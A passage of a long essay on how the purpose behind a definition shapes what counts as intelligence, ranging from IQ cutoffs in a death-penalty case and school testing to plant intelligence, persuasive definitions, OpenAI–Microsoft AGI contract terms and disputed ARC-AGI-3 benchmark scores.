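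The dispute over the arithmetic came from a disagreement about what the scores were for. Alito defined a person's "true" IQ as the score they would average over a long run of independent tests, and said that in any other sense there is no "real" IQ. This is close to Boring's definition. If the legal question is whether that average is 70 or below, Smith's trouble with buying groceries is irrelevant to it. Sotomayor, quoting *Hall*, replied that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". In her view, the scores, Smith's school records and his difficulties in daily life are all evidence of the condition. The trial judge had found the scores inconclusive and used this other evidence to decide that Smith was disabled.

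Alito's approach would make cases more predictable. The lower courts had admitted that Smith's life largely depended on which expert the judge believed. A rule about scores would reduce that kind of luck, but it could still pick out the wrong people. Sotomayor's approach is closer to that of clinicians, who don't diagnose disability from IQ scores alone. But it leaves more to the judge, and it still relies on a definition developed for a different purpose.

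On 21 May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding how courts should treat multiple scores. Four justices dissented. The dismissal left in place the ruling that Alabama may not execute Smith.

### Should schools drop the concept?

A court has to apply a definition of intellectual disability because the justices' reading of the Constitution depends on one. Schools have more freedom, and Gatley, who used to teach in England, argues that they should stop using the concept of intelligence altogether. The schools where she worked tested new pupils' general ability and used the results to predict their exam grades. They gave pupils these predictions as targets, judged teachers by them and eventually sent predicted grades to universities.

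Gatley finds that the concept of intelligence has two functions in education, selecting students for competitive places and deciding who needs support. Following Haslanger's method, she asks whether the concept serves legitimate purposes well, and she counts an educational concept as defective if it harms pupils or society. She thinks intelligence harms both. Low scorers lose confidence and opportunities, and the scores partly reflect family circumstances while appearing objective. In North Carolina, for example, a report predicted SAT scores 104 points lower for Black students than for White students, even after accounting for other factors. Unequal schooling could also produce this gap, so it doesn't prove that the test is biased, but it does count against the claim that such tests level out differences in students' backgrounds.

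She considers three ways to repair the concept:

- Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, defines intelligence as an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theory, which teachers can judge by watching pupils learn. Gatley replies that teachers have prejudices too.
- The psychologist Howard Gardner proposes several intelligences, such as linguistic and spatial. Most of them correlate closely with general intelligence, so many children would simply collect several bad labels instead of one.
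- The philosopher Catherine Malabou treats intelligence as something that communities develop. Gatley thinks this avoids the harm but is no help in deciding which pupil needs support.

She thinks schools should measure competence, meaning how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. Suppose a student wants to study medicine. If an intelligence test predicts low grades, a teacher may tell the student that they are the wrong sort of candidate. But if the student does badly on a science test, they can discuss with the teacher what went wrong and what might help.

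Gatley also considers the harm a label can do to the person who receives it, which the earlier calculations about planets and laser cutters left out. Unlike a machine, a child may be discouraged by being called unintelligent, so a definition could sort pupils correctly and still do more harm than good.

Measuring competence also has a drawback. Imagine two eleven-year-olds who can't read, one because she has never been to school and the other despite six years of good teaching. They have the same competence but probably need different help. Binet and Simon left reading out of their test to catch differences like this. Gatley could reply that a school should teach both children for a month and see how they get on, which would be fairer than a twenty-minute test. But the school would then be measuring how readily they learn, which is much the same as what Hand means by aptitude.

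Without tests, schools may also overlook able children. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) studied a large Florida school district that began testing every child for its gifted programme instead of waiting for parents and teachers to nominate them. Many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified. This is evidence against Gatley's claim that schools would lose little by giving up such tests, at least if they would rely on parents' and teachers' opinions instead.

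Much of the harm Gatley describes also comes from treating a score as permanent. The teacher in her example tells the student to give up medicine because of a prediction that Binet expressly refused to make. Gatley doesn't consider returning to Binet's more modest concept, in which a score describes only a child's present state and is a reason to offer help. She could reasonably reply that Binet stated his limits clearly in 1905, yet within twenty years prominent psychologists were using the scores to judge what children would become and which immigrants the country should admit.

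## Does defining intelligence by purpose dilute the concept?

Binet, Goddard and Brigham all said they were measuring intelligence, so readers could easily assume they meant the same thing. Critics might expect more of this confusion if everyone defines the word to suit their own purpose. Their *dilution objection* is that "intelligent" would then have too little meaning of its own. The objection combines four complaints that need separate answers: almost anything could count as intelligent; a new definition may answer a different question from the one people asked; people with different definitions may be unable to use each other's findings; and a definition made for one decision may fail for the next.

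### Is everything intelligent?

*Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (Trewavas, 2026) defines intelligence as behaviour that varies during an individual's lifetime in ways that make survival more likely. Trewavas, a plant biologist, took the definition from a 1974 book about animals and thinks it fits plants just as well. In dry soil, a *Polygonum* plant grows far more root and fewer leaves, and in shade it grows larger leaves that catch more light. An amoeba will eat a tiny cyst but reject a grain of sand of the same size. Trewavas considers that intelligent too, and concludes that life itself is intelligent.

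Many plant biologists, including Lincoln Taiz, object to calling plants intelligent. Some supporters of plant intelligence compare the root tip to a brain. According to *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Taiz and his colleagues replied that regulation goes on all over the plant. The whole plant could therefore count as a brain-like command centre, but then we would learn very little from the comparison. "Intelligent" has the same problem if it applies to every living thing, because a biologist who already knows that something is alive learns nothing more from hearing that it is intelligent.

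Experiments could settle part of this dispute, such as whether plants can learn by association. *Understanding otherness*, a 2025 editorial, reports that Paco Calvo and his colleagues, who defend plant intelligence, accept the need for more evidence. But both sides already know that roots respond to drought, and they can't settle by experiment whether to call that response intelligent.

Wang and Ji (2025) make a similar complaint about AI in *AGI as Second Being*. They argue that if intelligence is only a matter of performing well, a vast database or lookup table could count as intelligent, and "intelligence" would become a "mere engineering label".

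Someone who judges definitions by purpose can reject these broad ones too, because a word that applies to everything doesn't help anyone choose between things. If "intelligent" applied to every machine in the earlier planet example, the planners would get 2, the same as they get without any word. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* reports one objection from critics that calling plants intelligent is unnecessary. That is a good objection if biologists can say everything they need to about the *Polygonum* by calling it adaptable.

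Trewavas wants biologists to stop judging intelligence by the standards of one species. That purpose is reasonable, but it calls for a definition that *could* apply to any species, not one that every species meets. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, sets stricter conditions for a related term, "cognition". An organism must combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly among responses and use information from beyond the immediate stimulus. It must also adjust as a whole, in ways that can't be described as a simple response to a stimulus. A plant could meet these conditions without being conscious, but not everything that keeps an organism alive would count as cognition. Rosciglione finds no support for the stronger claim that plants solve problems consciously or by deliberation.

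The lookup table fails for any purpose that involves unexpected questions. To answer every possible string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any table somebody could build would have gaps, and a user with unusual questions would soon find them.

Wang and Ji hold that an intelligent system must generate new categories, reconcile them by giving reasons, and keep an identity over time, so a better test of performance would not satisfy them. One of their examples is a student who says today that the Earth is round and tomorrow that it is flat, and can't explain the change. We would hesitate to rely on that student's next answer, so consistency matters for at least one ordinary purpose. The broad thesis would exclude Wang and Ji's position if they would insist on their conditions even where these made no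 difference to what anyone could explain, predict or do.

### Does a new definition answer the old question?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson complained in 1963 that Carnap's method of explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. There seems to be no reason to say only one of them is wrong, but the plate can't be both warm and cold, so perhaps it is neither. If Jessica and Luke talk about temperature instead, the puzzle doesn't arise, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how the plate feels to them. But they still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning.

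"Intelligent" raises similar puzzles. Multiplying large numbers seems to take intelligence, and a calculator does it better than any of us, yet hardly anyone thinks a calculator is intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula would give the calculator a very low score because it can do so little else, but that doesn't explain why multiplication seemed to take intelligence. In the "Intelligence" section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggests that "intelligence" is our name for whichever of the mind's problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. If he is right, multiplication stops seeming intelligent once we know how a machine does it. His suggestion describes how people already use the word, which is the kind of help Strawson thought a puzzled person needs.

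Carnap tried to preserve some continuity by requiring that people be able to use the new concept in most cases where they had used the old one. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, and a scientific concept to a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for a microscope. On this analogy, a bacteriologist who uses a microtome isn't avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, replies that Strawson's inquirer, unlike the bacteriologist, is asking about the pocketknife, that is, about ordinary language. Maher adds that Carnap meant a new concept to replace the old one only in the contexts it was designed for.

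The planners are in the bacteriologist's position, because they want to choose a machine, not resolve a puzzle about the word "intelligent". Strawson's argument is also hard to use in defense of a single definition, because he assumes that the concepts we use depend on what we use them for.

A popular reply to Strawson is that a concept keeps its subject as long as it keeps its function. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, attributes this reply to Haslanger, Jennifer Nado and Amie Thomasson. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine that fits this reply. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, such as map coordinates, where (2, 5) and (5, 2) are different places. They require only that two pairs are equal only if their first members match and their second members match. One standard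 definition of (*x*, *y*) is the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}, which meets this requirement even though hardly anyone had it in mind when reading a map.

The reply is harder to apply when a concept has several functions. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, argues that people can always dispute whether a function has stayed the same, because they can describe it broadly or narrowly. For example, Haslanger thinks "family" has kept its function of helping us think about how people organise domestic life. A narrower description would give the concept different functions in 1952 and 2019, because Western law and custom centred domestic life on marriage between a man and a woman in 1952, and that had changed by 2019.

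Belleri's point creates a dilemma when applied to "intelligent". In broad terms, the planners and the workshop's owner both want the word to predict how well a machine will turn out, but that description doesn't help either of them choose a definition. In narrower terms, the planners want it to predict success on unfamiliar ground, and the owner wants it to predict work without accidents. Those descriptions are specific enough to choose definitions, but they also mean that the planners and the owner are talking about different subjects.

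Belleri would accept a change of subject if the inquirer was open to one from the start. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants to know about the things people now call fish. The astronomers who met in 2006 were looking for a new definition of "planet". They had found objects much like Pluto, one of them more massive, and had no good physical reason to count Pluto as a planet and leave out the rest. A judge who finds the word "intelligent" in a contract is in the child's position, while researchers choosing a measure for a new kind of machine are more like the astronomers.

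Queloz argues that keeping the same subject matters because we want a new concept to serve the concerns that gave us a reason to use the old one. When two groups have different concerns, each may have good reason to use a concept that the other should avoid. The planners and the owner therefore don't have to prove that they share a subject. But if they both keep saying "intelligent" while talking about different subjects, other people may not realise it.

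### Can people still use each other's findings?

Belleri gives an example of agreement in words only. A journalist reads two reports about a prisoner who suffered organ failure in custody. One uses a United Nations definition of torture, which requires severe suffering, and the other a US Justice Department definition, which required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or lasting impairment. Both reports say that the guards tortured the prisoner. If the prisoner had suffered severely without organ failure, the reports would have contradicted each other even if both had the facts right.

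The same thing can happen to research on intelligence. Suppose a study finds that hours of sleep correlate at 0.3 with intelligence under one definition, and a school uses another definition that correlates with the first at 0.9. The correlation between sleep and intelligence under the school's definition could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69. The school can be sure that it is positive only if the two definitions correlate above about 0.95. General factors from different sets of mental tests can correlate that strongly, but few pairs of rival definitions will.

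In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner proposed seven intelligences, including musical and bodily intelligence as well as linguistic and logical. He defined an intelligence, roughly, as an ability to solve problems or make things that some culture values. By that standard, an excellent dancer is highly intelligent. Critics objected that he had only renamed talents, since we don't usually think people who can't sing in tune have an intellectual disability.

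Gardner replied that he would happily call all his proposed intelligences talents, as long as his critics called language and logic talents too. This challenge is fair because anyone who wants to reserve "intelligence" for language and logic has to say why those abilities belong together and music doesn't belong with them. Their answer will probably mention what they want the word to explain or predict.

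The critics are right, though, that findings about general ability don't apply equally to everything called intelligence. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences Gardner had by then proposed. Results on the linguistic, logical and spatial tests were closely related to general ability, while results on the musical and bodily tests were related much more weakly. A teacher who reads that general ability predicts school marks can therefore draw some conclusion about a pupil's linguistic intelligence but very little about the pupil's musical intelligence. If Gardner had called the musical kind a talent, fewer teachers would have been tempted to apply the finding to it. He admitted that a book called *Seven Talents* would have attracted less attention.

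There is a similar confusion in the dispute about plants. *Debunking a myth*, a paper by critics of plant consciousness, objects that supporters often treat plant intelligence and plant consciousness as nearly the same thing and use the same arguments for both. A reader who accepts that plants are intelligent in Trewavas's sense may therefore conclude that they have experiences, which doesn't follow.

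### What if the next decision is different?

A general concept of intelligence may be worth keeping for decisions that nobody has foreseen, just as Carnap's pocketknife is worth carrying when you don't know what you will have to cut.

We can estimate when a general score is more useful than a special test. Suppose success at each job depends on only one ability, and every ability correlates at 0.7 with the general score and at 0.49 with every other ability. A special test that measures one ability perfectly correlates at 1 with success at its own job but at only 0.49 with success at any other, while the general score correlates at 0.7 with success at all of them. If the gain from using a test is proportional to its correlation with success, as in Schmidt and Hunter's formula for employers, the general score is better when fewer than about 41% of later decisions concern the special test's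 own job.

This advantage depends on abilities being correlated. If they were unrelated, no score based on old tests could predict a new ability. So the case for insurance is only as good as the realist's evidence for a general factor. That evidence is fairly strong for people and for current language models, but weaker for comparisons between the two.

An old general concept may also fail to cover new problems. Queloz sees no reason to expect that people facing the climate crisis will need the same concepts as medieval monks or Bronze Age chieftains. The everyday concept of intelligence developed among people, and it did not lead them to expect a machine like Armstrong's paperclip AI.

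Testers can also help with later decisions by publishing separate scores as well as a total, but no record can help when a decision depends on a property that nobody thought to test.

### Keep the word, split it or drop it?

The smallest change would be to keep one core meaning and add "for this job". The core might be skill at solving unfamiliar problems. "Intelligent enough for the planet" would then mean a machine has enough of this skill to cope there. This keeps the word close to ordinary usage and lets people compare findings about the same skill.

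One drawback is that listeners tend to forget the qualification, as many of Binet's readers did. Another is that the core doesn't cover everything people want to ask. The lathe hand from the earlier example is the better choice for the workshop because it handles tools safely, not because it is better at working things out.

A dispute that Queloz describes suggests we shouldn't stretch the core to include safety and good aims. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a definition of liberty under which it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people would still sometimes have to give up freedom for the sake of equality, and the definition would only hide their loss. Similarly, if "intelligent" implied good aims, nobody could call Armstrong's AI both intelligent and dangerous, and its neighbours need to know that it is both.

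A second remedy is to use separate words, such as "resourceful" for the planet and "safe" for the workshop. The earlier calculations showed how much two words can be worth. Separate words also greatly weaken Strawson's objection because, as Chalmers points out, someone who coins a new term can admit to changing the subject and explain why the new subject is interesting. A prefix, as in Block's "access consciousness", is a compromise that keeps some connection with the old word.

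The difficulty is getting other people to use the new words. Chalmers says his own attempts have failed much more often than they have succeeded, and that the successes were mostly technical terms in small academic communities. A new word also lacks the old one's place in society. "Civil union" could give same-sex couples some of what marriage provides, but not the associations or legal roles of the word "marriage".

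The third remedy is to drop the word and name the property. Yudkowsky recommends an exercise based on the party game Taboo, in which a player might have to describe baseball without saying "bat", "hit" or "base". Muehlhauser applies it to AI in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. He first describes two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Their disagreement disappears once they stop saying "sound", because one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing.

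Muehlhauser then replaces "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means achieving goals in many areas relative to the resources used. He includes efficiency because a gift of ten billion dollars would help him achieve more goals without making him more intelligent. Although he is demonstrating how to do without the word "intelligence", he keeps using it because it is shorter, and asks readers to substitute the longer phrase.

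Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a similar way to test whether a dispute is only about words, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree. If we ban "intelligent" from the argument about plants, a disagreement about evidence remains. *Plant cognition after Darwin* notes that other scientists need to replicate Monica Gagliano's experiments on plant learning. But the question of whether the drought-stricken *Polygonum* is intelligent, as well as adaptable, largely disappears.

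The replacement may also be as unclear as the original. In an imagined exchange with a critic, Minsky ends up replacing one vague word with three or four. He first defines "intelligence" as people usually do, as the ability to solve hard problems. The critic asks what counts as hard, since tiny coral animals build reefs larger than the pyramids. Minsky answers that the animals didn't work out how to do it; they follow procedures that evolution supplied. When the critic asks whether evolution is intelligent, Minsky says no, because we also expect intelligence to be quick.

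Minsky doubts that an old, vague word like "intelligence" has to stand for any definite thing, but he doesn't conclude that we should stop using it. He thinks we should explain how we use it and expect its meaning to change as psychologists learn more.

Dropping the word "intelligent" works best when people can say what they need to know. Belleri suggests that someone who asks whether whales are fish might do better to ask whether they breathe through gills. The workshop's owner can be just as specific, but the planners can't. Any phrase they found for coping with the unknown would be so close to the core meaning of "intelligent" that they may as well keep the word.

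### Which complaints survive?

Under the practical thesis, only decisions count as purposes, which makes it hard to answer the complaint that anything could count as intelligent. The owner will lend the laser cutter to the same machines whether they are labelled "intelligent", "safe" or "type B", so that decision gives the owner no reason to stay close to common usage. Under the broad thesis, the owner can have such a reason, because being understood by other people also counts as a purpose.

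The practical thesis is also of little use to someone who is puzzled by the calculator but has nothing to decide. Under the broad thesis, understanding the ordinary concept is a legitimate purpose, and describing how people use the word serves it. Strawson's objection then applies only when someone who wanted the ordinary concept explained is given a new definition instead.

Unforeseen decisions are a problem for the practical thesis because a decision that nobody has thought of can't justify a definition. Its defenders could say that preparing for the unknown is itself a decision, which is true for a buyer who has to choose a machine today. That reply is less convincing for a scientist who is building up results that other people may use in fifty years. Under the broad thesis, the scientist's work can count as a purpose even though nobody has a decision to make yet.

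The complaint about findings counts against both versions, and slightly more against the broad thesis, which allows more purposes and so perhaps more definitions. But people can weigh this drawback against the benefit of having definitions that suit them. In the original planet and workshop example, the best single definition was worth 5 in total, and two separate words were worth 7. The planners and the owner should therefore use both words unless the resulting confusion would reduce the total by more than 2.

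## Who chooses the purpose, and can a definition be bent to suit its author?

The planners and the workshop's owner want to be right about their machines, so neither would choose a definition that misled them. Other people gain from a particular verdict, whether or not it is right. A company may want customers to think its product is intelligent, and a school may save money if fewer children count as needing help. If purposes decide which definition is right, these people can claim that their definition is as good as anyone's.

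The philosopher Charles Stevenson described the usual way of bending a definition in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). Many words express praise or blame as well as describing something. A persuasive definition changes the description but keeps the praise or blame, which changes what people admire or despise. Stevenson imagines a community that calls people "cultured" if they are widely read and know the arts. Someone who values imagination more then announces that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity. Anyone who accepts this starts admiring different people, although nobody has given them a reason to. Stevenson noted that the words "true" and "real" often signal such definitions.

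"Intelligent" is a term of high praise, so it is well suited to persuasive definition. Gardner's choice of "intelligences" over "talents" fits the pattern, though he was open about how much the word mattered. Stevenson didn't think persuasive definitions were always wrong. He held that anyone who defines a strongly emotive word is pleading a cause, and some causes are good. So we need a way to tell whether a purpose has shaped a definition legitimately or corrupted it.

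### What a bent definition costs

Zack Davis suggests a way to do this in two calculations. The first, in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, starts with a factory worker whose boss promotes them to vice president without changing their duties, supervisor or wage of $9.50 an hour.

Davis then asks what happens when many companies do this. At first, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. The title tells a jobseeker exactly which pay level a job has, so it carries 0.918 bits of information about pay. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The figure here is lower because low pay is more likely.) Then half of the low-paid jobs get grand titles. A modest title still guarantees low pay, but a grand one now means high pay only half the time. The title now carries about 0.25 bits, a loss of almost three-quarters,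 although nobody's pay has changed. Some people with the new titles may gain for a while by applying to employers who haven't noticed the change.

The second calculation, in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, uses the blegg factory again. An engineer who programs the sorting system also owns a share of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays this firm $2 for each object the system labels a blegg and $1 for each rube. Labelling everything a blegg would get the engineer fired, so the engineer widens the category to include some extra objects.

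Davis measures how badly someone would guess an object's colour, shape and metal content from its label. The average squared error is 13.63 with no label, 1.38 with the honest categories and 4.12 with the stretched ones. Switching from the honest to the stretched categories raises the supplier's income per object from $1.44 to about $1.56. Suppose we score each set of categories by its error minus the supplier's income in cents, so that a lower score is better. The stretched categories then score −151.57 and the honest ones −142.62, so the engineer can truthfully say that the stretched categories serve the engineer's purpose better.

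Under Davis's rule for such cases, a purpose may determine what people are trying to predict and which errors matter most, but it may not reward the label itself. The payoffs in the earlier example fit this rule because the planners gained 10 when a machine explored well, whatever anyone called it. The engineer's payoff does not, since it depends on how the system labels an object, even if the object contains no vanadium.

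Announcing the definition doesn't fully solve the problem. Davis imagines two sellers who each deliver 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The first is lying, in a market where buyers know that a third of all "gold" is silver. The second openly uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers. Both buyers expect the same metal from the receipt, so the second buyer learns no more from the definition than the first does from the known rate of lying. However, Davis leaves out one advantage of an announced definition, which is that a buyer who finds a silver bar with an even number among the "gold" can prove that the seller broke the stated rule.

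### Categories made for people

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a looser rule in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He argues that King Solomon would not have been wrong to count whales as fish, because his officials needed boats to catch both. He compares categories to national borders, which can be convenient or harmful but not true or false. He applies this mainly to transgender people. Where the facts leave us a choice about how to use "man" and "woman", he thinks we should weigh the distress each choice causes.

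Solomon's grouping passes Davis's test because knowing that an animal lives in the sea helps the officials predict what they want to know. Davis rejects the comparison between categories and borders because a category lets people infer what they haven't seen from what they have, while a border settles whose police give orders in a place. For example, if the sorting system mislabels a rube as a blegg, the machine that processes vanadium ore wears down its drill bits.

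It is harder to decide whether a label's effect on the person who receives it may count. Taken strictly, Davis's rule would forbid a school to consider that calling a child unintelligent may discourage them, which is the harm that concerned Gatley. That seems too strict, because the discouragement is as real as the child's reading ability. Davis himself points out that a title is also part of the world once it is on a business card.

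A school can often respect both concerns by renaming a special class without changing who is in it. But if it changes the grouping by raising the bar for calling a child slow, it may spare some children's feelings and overlook some who need help. A better rule would let a label's effects count in choosing its definition, as long as the people who rely on the label know this and can still find out the underlying facts. Scott Alexander could say that his main example meets this condition, because a doctor can still ask a patient about anything relevant to treatment. Davis's calculations suggest looking for the harm of a changed definition in the predictions that listeners can no longer make.

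### A contract that paid for a label

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition was written to state OpenAI's mission of making sure that such systems benefit everyone. A company worried about machines taking over the economy has good reason to define them by the work they can do. OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, so the definition was meant to guide at least one decision.

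It is too loose to settle that decision, because "most" can be counted in different ways. Suppose a system outperforms people at all desk work, and desk work makes up 40% of jobs but 60% of pay. The system does most of the valuable work if we measure by pay, but less than half if we count jobs.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the term "AGI" through OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which therefore stood to lose rights once AGI arrived. Public reports indicate that OpenAI originally had the right to decide whether it had arrived, according to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. In December 2024 The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement contained a more exact test, under which OpenAI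 would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This is a bizarre definition of intelligence, because a brilliant system might fail the test if its owner gave it away, while a dull one might pass if it had a monopoly. But it suited the investors, who wanted to know whether they could expect their return before their rights ran out.

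Suppose OpenAI paid Microsoft $5 billion a year until AGI was declared. If the declaration came two years early, OpenAI would keep $10 billion that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft, even though the technology was the same. OpenAI would therefore benefit from a looser definition of AGI, and Microsoft from a stricter one.

To deal with this, the companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They also made less depend on the panel's verdict. OpenAI's payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 in any case.

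In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) said its payments would run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has a role. Either way, dates and sums of money, which an accountant can check, now settle most of what the definition used to settle.

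### One model, two verdicts

Researchers who want to track progress have less reason to care when a system counts as AGI. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that separates narrow systems from general ones and rates their performance against people. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the top tenth and a "virtuoso" system the top hundredth. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, since people can choose to limit how independently a capable system acts. The grid put ChatGPT and similar systems of the time at "emerging AGI", the lowest general level above no AI. This suits someone who wants to compare this year's models with last year's.

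Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors wanted to know which human abilities machines still lacked. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, from a leading theory of human mental testing and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and it means a system could reach 90% without being able to store long-term memories.

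GPT-5 therefore wasn't AGI by this definition. But it easily qualified if AGI means a system that beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, since few educated adults can translate Finnish, debug a program and summarise a contract in one afternoon. A client who needs the contract summarised tonight can use this looser definition, but an employer who wants a colleague to learn the business over a year should prefer the one that tests memory.

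Aguilera Briones points out that a claim can draw on both the demanding standard and the easy one. "Better than a well-educated adult" sounds like a demanding comparison across everything such an adult can do, but the evidence often comes from a list of tasks that somebody chose after building the system. In Stevenson's terms, the phrase keeps the prestige of the demanding standard while its factual content comes from the easy one.

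### "The AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this remark from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

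Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, soon said that AGI had arrived too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The charter's definition would have been the obvious one for Brockman to use. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work.

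In the same year, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to *It's Soon* (Kanchwala, 2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His proposed test is whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Brockman and Hassabis could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI is here.

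Outside review doesn't fill the gap. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

| Definition of AGI | Who chose the purpose | Who bears the errors | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Workers and investors who plan around the claim | Not until someone fixes a list of jobs |
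| Reported $100 billion test | OpenAI and Microsoft | Mostly the companies and their investors | No, the agreement was private |
| DeepMind's levels | Google DeepMind's researchers | People who compare models by level | Partly, since the choice of tests is open |
| Ten human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Researchers who work on the wrong weakness | Largely, by repeating the tests |
| "The AGI era" | OpenAI's president | Customers who take it as a description | No, it comes with no test |

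In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a declaration of AGI would not tell businesses how to plan or governments how to respond. If they are right, most people who ask "Is it AGI?" have no decision that depends on the answer. Microsoft once had a strong reason to ask, but the new terms of its agreement with OpenAI have removed most of it.

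### Do the goalposts move whenever machines succeed?

Developers complain in turn that critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. After that, hardly anyone treated chess as a test of general intelligence.

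Dropping the chess test was reasonable, because Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without the other abilities that had seemed to go with the skill in people. Davis gives the analogy of a harmless butterfly that evolves the wing markings of a poisonous one. A bird that discovers this should start looking for a different sign of poison, and there is nothing unfair about the change.

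Other changes to the definition do deserve the complaint about moving the goalposts. A critic who demands that a machine write a great symphony has set a standard that almost every human fails. If critics can't name any result that would change their minds, they haven't set a standard at all. Companies can also lower the standard, as when one promises systems that outperform people at most valuable work and later announces an "era" instead.

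Chollet's puzzles are a good test case because their makers keep replacing them. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems in the second version. The third, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI.

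Chollet had announced the rule behind that refusal in advance, though the refusal can look like moving the goalposts. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On that definition, passing one test is never enough, and searching for new tasks is part of the procedure. The rule is fair as long as the search is honest and can end without finding any such tasks. But it gives a lot of power to the people searching, who have spent years arguing that earlier models fell short.

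A developer can also influence a result through the software that connects the model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses, and 99.9% with a setup built around OpenAI's own service, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard setup, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

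OpenAI had some reason to prefer its own setup. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at these games. A customer who will use the model with those settings on should look at the higher score, while someone comparing models from different companies needs the standard one. The foundation plans to publish both, so readers can choose the score that suits their question.

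### A procedure for judging AGI claims

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge definitions of AGI for one purpose, which is to let independent evaluators settle in public whether a system qualifies. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions:

- Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
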